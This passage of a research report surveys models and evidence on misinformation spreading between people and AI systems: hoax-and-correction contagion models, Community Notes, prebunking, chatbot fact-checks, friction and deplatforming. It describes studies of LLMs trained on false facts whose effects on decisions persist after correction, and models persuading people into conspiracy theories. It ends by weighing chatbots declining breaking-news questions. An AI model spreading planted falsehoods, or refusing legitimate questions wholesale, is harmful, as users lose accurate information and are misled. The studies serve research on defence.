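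Model collapse depends largely on whether AI-generated text replaces human text or is added to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, but that keeping and accumulating real data can reduce the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a study in which errors levelled off under one version of this approach, but also work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted even with a mix of real and synthetic data.

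These findings may be compatible, because researchers use "collapse" for different outcomes. According to *Context Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues showed that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. A model's errors can level off rather than grow steadily, and still be higher than they would have been with clean data.

Model collapse also differs from the spread of a false claim because it can erase rare truths and rare falsehoods alike, while a false claim that many pages repeat is more likely to survive. Collapse threatens accuracy because a model may lose information from the few reliable pages on an obscure subject, which would make a data void worse.

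In *Quantifying the uncertainty of LLM hallucination spreading in complex adaptive social networks*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how false claims spread from AI systems to people. They instructed LLMs to produce false answers, dialogue and summaries, then simulated how these would spread through a social network. The simulated people differed in their willingness to share, which the researchers based on the number of links people had in Facebook data, and in their ability to recognise falsehoods, which they based on levels of education.

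Nothing in this simulation passes from people back to AI, so R_ha = 0 in the two-type model. AI can increase the number of people who spread a claim, but it cannot make its spread grow if R_hh and R_aa are both below 1. The simulation also used an LLM to judge how hard each falsehood was to recognise, but people may find different falsehoods convincing. Having many Facebook friends also does not necessarily make someone more willing to share.

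### No measured rates for the full loop

Nobody has fitted any of these models to records of false claims passing from people to AI systems and back. Bos and Bosi did not estimate their parameters from data, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments as future work. Hao and colleagues used real data to choose the traits of simulated people. Qiu and colleagues tested a prediction of their model but did not measure either level of trust.

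Existing experiments do not provide the missing rates either. To estimate R_ha from Guerra and colleagues' figure of 31% for planted pages, researchers would also need to know how often a person who spreads a claim publishes something a chatbot can find, and how often anyone then asks the chatbot about the claim. For R_ah, Costello and colleagues measured only people's stated willingness to post.

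AI could increase or decrease stability, depending on how much human communication it replaces. Researchers could investigate this without measuring the whole loop by randomly giving some people access to a chatbot and counting how often they discuss a claim with others.

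## Fact-checks and corrections

People and AI systems can repeat corrections as well as false claims, so researchers model a correction as a second contagion that competes with the false claim for the same people. In most of these models, the correction can prevail, but only under conditions that real fact-checks often don't meet.

### A hoax and its correction in the same network

Tambuscio, Ruffo and colleagues (2015), in *Fact-checking Effect on Viral Hoaxes*, put each person in one of three states. Susceptible people have no view, believers accept the hoax and spread it, and fact-checkers know it is false and spread the correction. At each step, a susceptible person with n_B believing contacts and n_F fact-checking contacts becomes a believer with probability f or a fact-checker with probability g:

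f = β × n_B(1 + α) / [n_B(1 + α) + n_F(1 − α)]

g = β × n_F(1 − α) / [n_B(1 + α) + n_F(1 − α)]

Here β is the spreading rate and α is the hoax's credibility, from 0 to just under 1. If α = 0.3, a person with equal numbers of believing and fact-checking contacts has a 65% chance of believing the hoax when they take up a view. Believers look the story up and become fact-checkers with probability p_verify per step. Believers and fact-checkers both forget with probability p_forget, which makes them susceptible again.

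The hoax eventually disappears if:

p_verify ≥ [2α/(1 − α)] × p_forget

Tambuscio and colleagues concluded from their simulations that a fairly small amount of checking can remove even a very credible hoax. But their formula requires much more checking as the hoax's credibility, α, rises. Believers have to check the story 0.86 times as often as they forget it when α = 0.3, which is plausible, but eight times as often when α = 0.8.

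The spreading rate β does not appear in the condition because faster sharing helps the hoax and the correction equally. Forgetting favours the hoax, although it helped to end rumours in the simpler models. People who forget the correction become susceptible again, and the hoax is more persuasive to them than the correction.

The result depends heavily on believers checking the hoax for themselves. If p_verify is zero, no hoax with a credibility advantage meets the condition. In a later paper, *Fact-checking strategies to limit urban legends spreading in a segregated society*, the team called its original model "optimistic" for this reason and removed the checking step. It then tried different ways of placing permanent fact-checkers in the network, but few had much chance of working. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, encouraging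 people to verify raises the ratio of truth to rumour, while injecting true messages fails in the long run.

Contact between credulous and sceptical groups can spread either a hoax or its correction. *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking* (Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues, 2016) reports that links between the groups spread the correction to credulous people when people forgot slowly, but spread the hoax to sceptics when people forgot quickly.

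### Corrections that only believers find interesting

People who already know the truth may see little reason to repeat it. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) model this problem in *The SIS Competition Model for Conflicting Rumors*. In their model, each person accepts either the false claim or the correction, and is either spreading it or silent, which gives four states. The correction has one reproduction number among people who already accept it and another among people it converts from the false claim.

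They proved that a correction can eliminate belief in a false claim only if its reproduction number among people who already accept the correction is above 1. Suppose the number is 0.6 among those people and 3 among believers, who find the correction startling. The correction spreads well at first, but slows as fewer believers remain. Its overall reproduction number falls to 1 when about 17% of people still believe the claim, since 0.6 × 0.83 + 3 × 0.17 ≈ 1. After that, the correction starts to die out, and the remaining believers can start spreading the claim again.

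The initial share of supporters also matters when people rarely change their minds. In one of Takiguchi and Nemoto's examples, an opinion needs 56.6% initial support to survive. It spreads to the whole population if 57% hold it at the start but disappears if 56% do, even though it is slightly more contagious than the opposing opinion. A correction that arrives after most people have made up their minds could therefore lose to a less contagious falsehood.

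Informed people may also keep quiet. Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, simulated a true warning competing with a false reassurance. In the model, people need reinforcement from several contacts, favour good news, and speak up only if they feel enough support around them. In sparse networks, 43% of people ended up correctly informed when the first people to hold the warning were chosen at random, compared with 31% when those people were inclined to censor themselves and 51% when they were outspoken.

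Krishna and colleagues compared their model with online experiments in which groups of 10 to 60 people passed on "safe" or "danger" signals before a possible disaster. The simulated and real curves mostly did not differ significantly. Most rumour models have weaker support, but the team also used experiments to estimate the model's behavioural parameters and tested the outspoken messengers only in simulation.

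Recruiting the most popular users to spread a correction can waste effort because their audiences overlap. Ghorbani, Jiao and Zhou (2026), in *Locating Debunkers for Rumor Mitigation in Directed Networks*, simulated rumours on ten real networks and recruited 0.1% of users to spread a correction. On data from the former social network Google+, the rumour infected 8.1% of users when the recruits were the accounts with the largest audiences, and 3.3% when the selection also favoured accounts that reached new people. On Twitter data the improvement was much smaller, from 7.7% to 6.8%.

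### The cost of a late correction

In Ghorbani and colleagues' model, the rumour and the correction start at the same time, which almost never happens in practice. Tambuscio and colleagues left the delay before a correction for future work. *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (2026) includes a delay to represent the time that people and institutions take to respond.

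Suppose a claim's audience doubles every two hours, and a correction spreads equally fast but starts six hours later. The claim's audience doubles three times in those six hours, so the correction's audience stays at one-eighth of the claim's for as long as both keep growing.

Delay also weakens a correction that a platform attaches to the post itself. Suppose half of a post's remaining reposts arrive in each six-hour period, and a note reduces all later reposts by 46%:

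| Time until the note appears | Reposts still to come | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 41% |
| 3 hours | 71% | 33% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 23% |
| 12 hours | 25% | 12% |
| 24 hours | 6% | 3% |

Even a note that stopped every later repost would reduce total reposts by only 25% if it appeared after 12 hours. The weaker note would reduce them by more than 25% if it appeared after three hours.

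### Community Notes

Any participating X user can propose a Community Note on a post, and other users rate whether it is helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X's software does not ask raters about their politics. It infers their positions from their past ratings, using a model that in its basic form is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

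Here μ is the average rating, i_u is the rater's general generosity, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the software estimates from the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the product f_u × f_n accounts for its good ratings. The term i_n is high only if the note gets better ratings than shared viewpoints would predict, and X publishes the note if i_n passes a threshold. A note can therefore go unpublished despite hundreds of good ratings if they all come from one side.

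In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 on which users had proposed notes. X attached a note to 6,757 of them. For each one, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts without published notes whose reposts, likes, replies and views had grown in the same way until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and its control after that point.

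| | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The two figures for reposts imply that about three-quarters of them came before the note. In the invented example above, that corresponds to a 12-hour delay.

If journalists debunked a post at about the time its note appeared, the synthetic control estimate of the note's effect would wrongly include the effect of their debunking. When the team pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, it found no effect in that hour. This is evidence against a difference in trend before the note, but it doesn't rule out an event that coincided with the note.

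An experiment by X also found that notes made individual users 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. This could explain the larger fall that Slaughter and colleagues found, because each prevented repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed. If a post's reproduction number is 0.5 without a note and each person becomes 30% less likely to repost it, the total number of later reposts falls by 46%.

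In 2024, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues compared engagement with misleading posts before and after X introduced Community Notes to more users, and found no significant reduction. In another study, Chuai and co-authors estimated that notes cut later reposts by about 60%, but concluded that they probably appear too late to affect a post's most viral stage.

These results are compatible. In the data from Slaughter and colleagues, only 16.9% of posts with a proposed note ever had one published. If the other posts attracted similar numbers of reposts, an 11.6% fall in reposts on 16.9% of posts is a fall of about 2% overall, which would be very hard to detect in a before-and-after comparison of the whole platform. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary, so X could not solve the problem of low coverage just by publishing them all.

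Posts with notes also had shorter chains of reposts than controls that grew by the same amount, but their cascades were about as broad. Notes therefore seem to discourage people from reposting someone else's repost more than from reposting directly from the original account.

### Warning people before exposure

Prebunking avoids the delay by warning people before they encounter a claim. Researchers also call it inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. A prebunk can refute a specific claim or teach people to recognise a technique, such as scapegoating, that many false claims share.

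The best-known field test used YouTube's advertising slots. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Misinformation Experiment has Potential to ‘Inoculate’ Millions of Social Media Users* (2022), psychologists from Cambridge and Bristol worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on 90-second clips about manipulation techniques. YouTube then asked some people who had seen the clips, and a control group who had not, to identify the technique in an example. Those who had seen the clips did about 5% better on average. Goldberg, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2022) that the team had not yet tested whether the clips affected the sharing of misinformation.

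A 2025 field study on Instagram found a much larger effect. Researchers in the United Kingdom showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to about 376,000 users. In a quiz, those who had seen it were 21 percentage points better than a control group at spotting emotional manipulation in a headline, and the researchers could still detect a difference five months later. But only 806 people answered the quiz, and they may pay more attention than most users.

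People who can recognise a technique in a quiz may still repeat a false claim. This kind of training would also do little against a falsehood written in sober language, such as the abstract of the bixonimania trial.

*Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) tested both what people chose to read and what they believed. Inoculation steered participants away from unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation's effect on those who saw it. In epidemic terms, it reduced exposure but not the chance of infection after exposure. Active practice may work better than a passive warning. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, people who debated with a chatbot became more resistant than people who only read about the facts.

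### Chatbots as fact-checkers

AI systems can write a correction in seconds, which would reduce delays if writing were the main obstacle. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI systems propose Community Notes. People still rate these notes, and an AI-written note needs the same agreement among raters with different viewpoints as any other note.

Faster drafting solves only part of the problem, since most posts with a proposed note lacked agreement among raters. Many extra drafts could even slow the process by leaving fewer raters for each note. AI could help more by writing notes that both sides accept. In a 2024 experiment, researchers had an LLM combine existing notes on a post into a new one, and participants preferred it to the best human note about three-quarters of the time.

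X users can also skip the notes system and ask Grok whether a post is true, and its reply appears without anyone having to agree to it first. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied more than a million such requests from 2025, made to Grok and to a similar account run by Perplexity. The two bots agreed on only about half of the posts they both rated. In a small sample also checked by professional fact-checkers, Grok matched their ratings about 55% of the time. Professional fact-checkers matched one another only 64% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from posts that are hard to judge.

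Wrong or unsure verdicts can do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an experiment led by Matthew DeVerna, showed people political headlines with or without fact-checks by ChatGPT. The chatbot had judged 20 true and 20 false headlines as follows:

| ChatGPT's verdict | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False | 18 | 4 |
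| Unsure | 2 | 13 |
| True | 0 | 3 |

In one study, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

The reliability of a "false" verdict also depends on how many of the headlines being checked are false. If someone used this version of ChatGPT to check 1,000 headlines of which 50 were false, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 190 true ones, so about four in five of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. People mostly ask about posts they already doubt, so the real share of false headlines is probably higher than that, and the 20% error rate on true headlines is based on only four cases. DeVerna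 told PsyPost that this version of ChatGPT was already outdated (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*).

Later models still need human fact-checkers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Standard models did poorly, including those that reason at length before answering, and web search helped moderately. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models did far better when researchers gave them relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

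Those summaries essentially contained the answer, so the improvement shows that models can find and apply an existing verdict. It is only weak evidence of how well they judge new claims, for which no verdict exists.

### Conversations that lower belief

A longer exchange can reduce false beliefs more than a one-line verdict. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with an LLM that generated counterarguments to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

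In a follow-up, the team varied the model's instructions to find out why this worked. The effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without presenting facts and evidence. However, the team's 2026 experiments showed that models can also talk people into a conspiracy theory, so the format does not by itself favour the truth.

These conversations probably work partly because the model can respond to each person's own reasons, which a published fact-check cannot do. Partisan identity may also matter less when the corrector is a machine. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones to make Republicans less likely to share false posts by other Republicans.

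The main limit of this approach is its reach. Researchers paid the participants to talk to the model, and nobody knows how many committed believers would start such a conversation themselves. A correction also reaches other people only if the recipient passes it on.

### What fact-checks do to the models' own answers

Fact-checkers write for people, but AI systems can take in their articles as well, through both retrieval and training.

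Full Fact (2026) asked models the same questions before and after it published its fact-checks. Three of the claims each drew wrong answers from at least three models beforehand and at least one afterwards: a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and a wrongly dated video of a march. Full Fact lists 11 wrong answers on these claims before publication and four afterwards. Some of the corrected answers cited the fact-check, which is good evidence that the models had retrieved it.

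The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Because answers vary, some models that were wrong the first time would have been right on a second attempt anyway. Other outlets may also have published fact-checks in the meantime. Full Fact could have separated these effects by asking again about similar claims it had not yet covered. All five remaining errors concerned pictures or video, perhaps because a model has to recognise the image before it can find the article about it.

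Chatbots that search the web can also carry corrections from one language to another. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the Turkish page and gave him its contents in English. Few people searching in English would have found that page.

The evidence on training comes mainly from *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, which matches work that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich described to NPR. The researchers tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left the matter unclear in 16%. They rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76%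 of the rest.

Outright repetition was already rare, so most of the difference must come from unclear answers. A user who gets a firm rejection instead of a vague reply is presumably less likely to repeat the claim, but the study did not measure that.

The study also did not assign fact-checks at random. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other reliable outlets are more likely to cover too, and that coverage could help the models just as much. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 of the 63 fabrications had a fact-check, so the sample is smaller than the total of 2,268 answers makes it seem. The best evidence for a direct effect comes from an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory, which found that models reproduced the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those had appeared in time for training. A stronger test would turn web search off and compare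 fabrications that fact-checkers debunked shortly before a model's training cut-off with those debunked shortly after it.

Correcting a model's answer may also leave other effects of the false claim in place. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. The models gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the corresponding wrong choice 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Further training on the truth restored the correct answers to direct questions but did not undo the effect on decisions.

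Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Some models stopped producing the inflated number but still produced the claim that people had been arrested for arson. The posts' misleading wording led to that claim even when the training text gave the number as 24 throughout. A fact-check that corrected only the number would not have addressed that claim.

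## Friction and limits on reach

Friction is a small added effort, delay or prompt before someone passes a post on. It can apply to every post from the start, whereas a fact-checker can correct a claim only after somebody has established that it is false. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) lists reminders to think before sharing among the low-cost alternatives to fact-checking. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms should slow users down by design, but does not test this. Platforms can also limit reach by showing a post to fewer people or removing the account behind it.

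### What a 20% cut in sharing does

In an epidemic model, friction lowers the transmission rate β, and R falls in proportion. If people become 20% less likely to pass on a claim with R = 1.1, R drops to 0.88 and the claim dies out. If R starts at 2, the same reduction leaves it at 1.6, and the claim still reaches most people.

| R before | R after | Reach before | Reach after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 10 posts per chain | 3.6 posts per chain |
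| 1.1 | 0.88 | 18% of people | About 8 posts per chain |
| 2 | 1.6 | 80% of people | 64% of people |
| 3 | 2.4 | 94% of people | 88% of people |

The cut does little at R = 2 because many people would have heard the claim more than once. The average person hears it 1.6 times without friction and about once with it, and once is often enough. Cutting sharing by a fraction c stops a claim only if its R is below 1/(1 − c), which is 1.25 for a 20% cut. Stopping a claim with R = 2 takes a 50% cut.

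Friction on every post also slows true claims, and it can hurt them more than false ones. Suppose a false claim has R = 1.3 and a true one has R = 1.1. A 20% cut lowers them to 1.04 and 0.88, so the true claim dies out while the false one keeps spreading. Many researchers therefore look for friction that affects false claims more than true ones.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

People often share headlines they could recognise as false. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. Participants were 56 percentage points more likely to rate a true headline as accurate than a false one, but only 6 points more likely to consider sharing it. For example,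 16% of Republicans believed a false headline about arrests of migrants with suicide vests, but 51% would consider sharing it.

In another experiment, participants judged each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. The researchers attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief and 16% to willingness to share headlines that participants knew were false. A reminder to think about accuracy mainly addresses inattention.

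Such a reminder, called an accuracy prompt, often asks people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on intentions to share true ones. The gap between intentions to share true and false headlines grew by 72%, from about 5 points to 9 on a 100-point scale.

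Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) found no significant effect among their first 701 participants and a small one after adding 882 more. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports an experiment on Facebook Messenger in which prompts reduced the sharing of misinformation by 4.9%.

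The largest tests measured what people posted. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that placed accuracy prompts in advertising slots. A team at Meta ran the Facebook experiment on 33 million users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the proportion who shared any in the hour after the first prompt fell by 2.6%. The team found no significant effect on the sharing of other posts, or on misinformation sharing over the full three weeks, in which users received about three prompts. On Twitter, academics showed users about three prompts a day for more than a week, and those users became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content.

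| Test of accuracy prompts | Fall in sharing of false or low-quality content | Highest R at which that fall would stop a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pooled survey experiments | 10% | 1.11 |
| Kenya and Nigeria | 4.9% | 1.05 |
| Twitter, three prompts a day | 3.7–6.3% | 1.04–1.07 |
| Facebook, the hour after one prompt | 2.6% | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated as if everyone would respond as the tested people did. The field figures may understate the effect of a prompt beside the share button, since many users scroll past ads. The survey figures probably overstate it, because participants know researchers are watching and have nothing else competing for their attention.

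### An extra click, a warning or a fact-check

Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, compared several measures in one experiment during the 2022 US midterm campaign. They showed 3,501 American Twitter users two true and two false political tweets, then asked whether they wanted to retweet one. With no measure in place, 28% chose a false tweet and 30% a true one.

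| Measure before the choice | Change in sharing of false tweets (percentage points) | Change in sharing of true tweets (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| An extra confirmation click | −3.6 | No effect |
| A warning that much false news is circulating | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| An offer of fact-checks of the false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| A request to rate the tweets' accuracy and political slant | −14.1 | No effect |

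The extra click, which only added effort, had the smallest effect. Guriev and colleagues rank the warning first because it also raised the sharing of true tweets. But participants could share only one tweet, so someone who decided against a false one might have shared a true one instead. With the warning, the proportion who shared anything fell from 58% to about 55%, so switching could explain the whole increase for true tweets. Users of a real platform can share more than one post, so a warning there might not increase the sharing of true claims.

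The team also estimated that all four measures worked mainly by making people think about their reputation and by adding effort. Almost none of the effect came from changing what people believed about the tweets, even for the offer of fact-checks.

### Twitter's own prompts

In 2020, Twitter tested a prompt that suggested opening an article before retweeting it. According to Neowin (2020), the company announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Some people then decided not to retweet, but Twitter did not say how many, or whether the articles were true. The figures therefore show that people read more, which may do little good if the article is false.

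On 20 October 2020, Twitter also began prompting users to add a comment before they retweeted. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that sharing fell significantly, but more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. Ershov and Morales attribute the difference to conservatives' weaker response to the prompt. Grinberg and colleagues found in their 2016 data that people on the right were the most likely to share links to fake news sources. If that was still true in 2020, the prompt had the least effect on the group in which it could have prevented the most false posts.

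### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so it cannot judge their content, but it can limit forwarding. In 2019, it stopped users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. In April 2020, it reduced the limit to one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded more than five times (MacRumors, 2020). Users can still forward such a message to one chat after another, so the rule adds effort but does not limit the total number of chats.

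WhatsApp later said that the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%, according to 9to5Google, but this figure may exaggerate the fall in spread. Poynter (2018) reported that fact-checkers in Brazil had already seen people save pictures and videos to their phones and send them as new messages. These messages don't carry the "forwarded" label, so WhatsApp's count could fall even if just as many people received the picture or video.

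*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) tested the five-chat limit in an epidemic model that used data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit slowed false claims considerably but did not stop highly viral ones from spreading through public groups. The model has susceptible, exposed and infected states but none for people who have stopped spreading the claim, so a limit can delay a claim much more easily than it can end its spread.

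Delay can still narrow the gap between a claim and its correction. In the earlier example, the audience for a correction that started six hours late stayed at an eighth the size of the claim's. If friction slowed both from doubling every two hours to every four, it would stay at about a third.

Shorter chains may also keep messages more accurate. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, model messages that can change with each retelling. If each retelling has a 10% chance of corrupting a message, 73% of messages survive three retellings intact, but only 12% survive twenty. In the model, the number of sources a person needs to learn the truth grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so a cap on forwarding can help. However, WhatsApp's limits apply only to forwarding, which copies a message exactly. People can still retype a message, which is when it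 is most likely to change.

### Friction that teaches something

Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, propose combining friction with a short lesson, such as a quiz on the platform's rules. They base the proposal on a simulation they first described in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023). In it, 1,000 simulated users write posts and repost from feeds of 15 items, favouring the most engaging ones. A post's quality has no effect on how engaging it is. Friction blocks some reposts at random, and users who encounter it may then start choosing posts by quality.

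Friction alone reduced the number of reposts without raising their average quality. This result was almost built into the simulation, which blocked good and bad posts alike. When friction blocked 10% of reposts and users always applied the lesson, average quality rose by more than a third, to about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached 0.41 when they applied the lesson half the time. Blocking more reposts did not improve quality further, because blocked users could not act on what they had learned.

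A small amount of friction has a large effect in this simulation partly because users never forget what it teaches them. After being blocked once, a user keeps the same chance of choosing by quality for the rest of the run, and at the 10% setting the average user is first blocked within about 20 actions. Real users may forget, as the three-week result on Facebook suggests. The University of Copenhagen (2025) says the team's next step is a test in real-world settings.

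### Down-ranking and removing accounts

Down-ranking lowers R by showing a post to fewer people, even if those people are just as willing to share it. An earlier version of Ershov and Morales's paper also covered a change Facebook made to its news feed before the 2020 election to make some content less visible. News sharing fell, and the size of the fall varied with an outlet's factual accuracy and political slant.

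Facebook also reduces the reach of accounts that repeatedly post misinformation. Research that Jahn and colleagues cite found that engagement with these accounts fell at first, but the accounts could make up for the drop by posting more and gaining followers. They could also get the restriction lifted by deleting the posts that fact-checkers had flagged.

Removing an account is harder to get around. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suddenly removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that the removals reduced the circulation of misinformation. In one analysis, reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair, they compared people who had followed the removed accounts with people who had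 not, before 6 January and after 12 January.

This comparison allows for anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in the election. It is less able to separate the effect of the removals from the effect of the attack. Followers of the removed accounts had probably paid more attention to claims of election fraud, so the attack may have changed their behaviour more than other people's. The fall in circulation is therefore good evidence that the removals helped, but weaker evidence of how large their effect was.

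The removed users can also take their claims to other platforms, which a study of Twitter doesn't cover. Tech Policy Press describes earlier findings on account removal as contradictory, but says there is evidence that it can reduce harm even when users move. Their new audiences are usually smaller, but may also be more receptive and more tightly connected, which would favour claims that need reinforcement from several people to spread.

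The main objection to removal is that it restricts speech. Removing an account that posts false claims usually silences true claims and opinions too. It also leaves a private company to decide what is true. Governments have limited power to decide this instead. Guriev and colleagues say that regulating content is unconstitutional in the United States, and that the European Union can only require platforms to act against illegal content, while much misinformation is legal. Accuracy prompts and forwarding limits largely avoid this objection because nobody has to rule on a particular claim. Down-ranking is still open to the objection if the platform chooses which posts to demote, and users may never find out that their posts were demoted.

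### Combining modest measures

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated what several of these measures would have done to false and misleading stories about the 2020 US election. They divided the posts into surges of activity and fitted a model to each one in five-minute steps:

expected posts(t) = e^(a + b × v(t − 1))

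v(t) = d(t) × v(t − 1) + log F(t − 1)

Here F is the combined follower count of everyone who posted in a step, and v, which the team calls virality, represents how much attention the story is getting. The decay factor d shrinks as the surge ages, and a and b set how attention turns into posts. The model worked well for 454 of 544 surges, which contained about 10.5 million posts. The team then changed the model to represent each measure and reran the surges.

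To represent a prompt, they reduced everyone's follower count by the same percentage. The total number of posts fell by more than that percentage, because each prevented post also prevents later ones. A simple chain of reposts with R = 0.78 gives nearly the same results:

| Reduction in individual sharing | Fall in total posts, Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Fall in a simple chain with R = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
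| 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 26% | 26% |
| 20% | 40% | 41% |
| 40% | 56% | 59% |

Removing every post about a story after four hours cut the total by 56%, and doing so after 30 minutes cut it by 94%. Banning verified accounts after their third false story cut it by about 13%, with a wide margin of error. Bans based on follower counts had a large effect only if they extended down to accounts with around 10,000 followers, which meant removing tens of thousands of users. Needing that many bans is compatible with the finding that 0.3% of users posted most links to fake news sources, since 0.3% of 50 million users is 150,000 accounts.

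The team also tested a "circuit breaker" that reduces a story's virality by 10%, for example by no longer recommending it. Applying it to every story after four hours cut total posts by 45%. A 10% reduction is much stronger than it sounds because the model uses the logarithm of the number of followers, so the effect is the same as shrinking an audience of 1 million to 1,000,000^0.9, or about 250,000.

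The combined package included a prompt that reduced sharing by 10%, circuit breakers on 5% of content after two hours, and removal of a fifth of that content after four hours. Accounts that Twitter had already removed stayed off the platform, and verified or very large accounts faced a three-strikes rule. The package cut total posts by 53%. Since the circuit breakers applied to so little content, nearly all of the reduction must come from the prompt and the bans.

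The 53% estimate depends on the prompt continuing to reduce sharing by 10%, a figure from surveys. The field experiments found reductions of 2.6% to 6.3%, and the model gives a fall of only 15% for a prompt that reduces sharing by 5%. The model also leaves out other platforms and assumes that nobody takes over a banned account's role. Bak-Coleman and colleagues excluded surges that the model fitted poorly, along with the stories about Dominion voting machines, where news coverage probably mattered more than followers. They acknowledge that they could not test the package experimentally. Their result makes a good case for combining measures, but 53% is probably optimistic.

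### Friction for AI systems

Friction works on people partly because effort puts them off. In an experiment by Guriev and colleagues, an extra click stopped about one in eight people who would otherwise have shared a false tweet. An extra click takes an AI agent almost no effort, and an agent built on a capable LLM could also pass a quiz on a platform's rules. Friction for AI systems therefore has to take other forms, such as a rule that makes the system wait, check again or post less.

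One proposal is for chatbots to decline or delay answers about breaking news. None of the chatbot audits described earlier tested this, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about a story, half of them in the first 12 hours. In that period 30% of its answers are wrong, and afterwards 10% are. Declining to answer for the first 12 hours would prevent 150 of the 200 false answers, but it would also withhold 350 correct ones.

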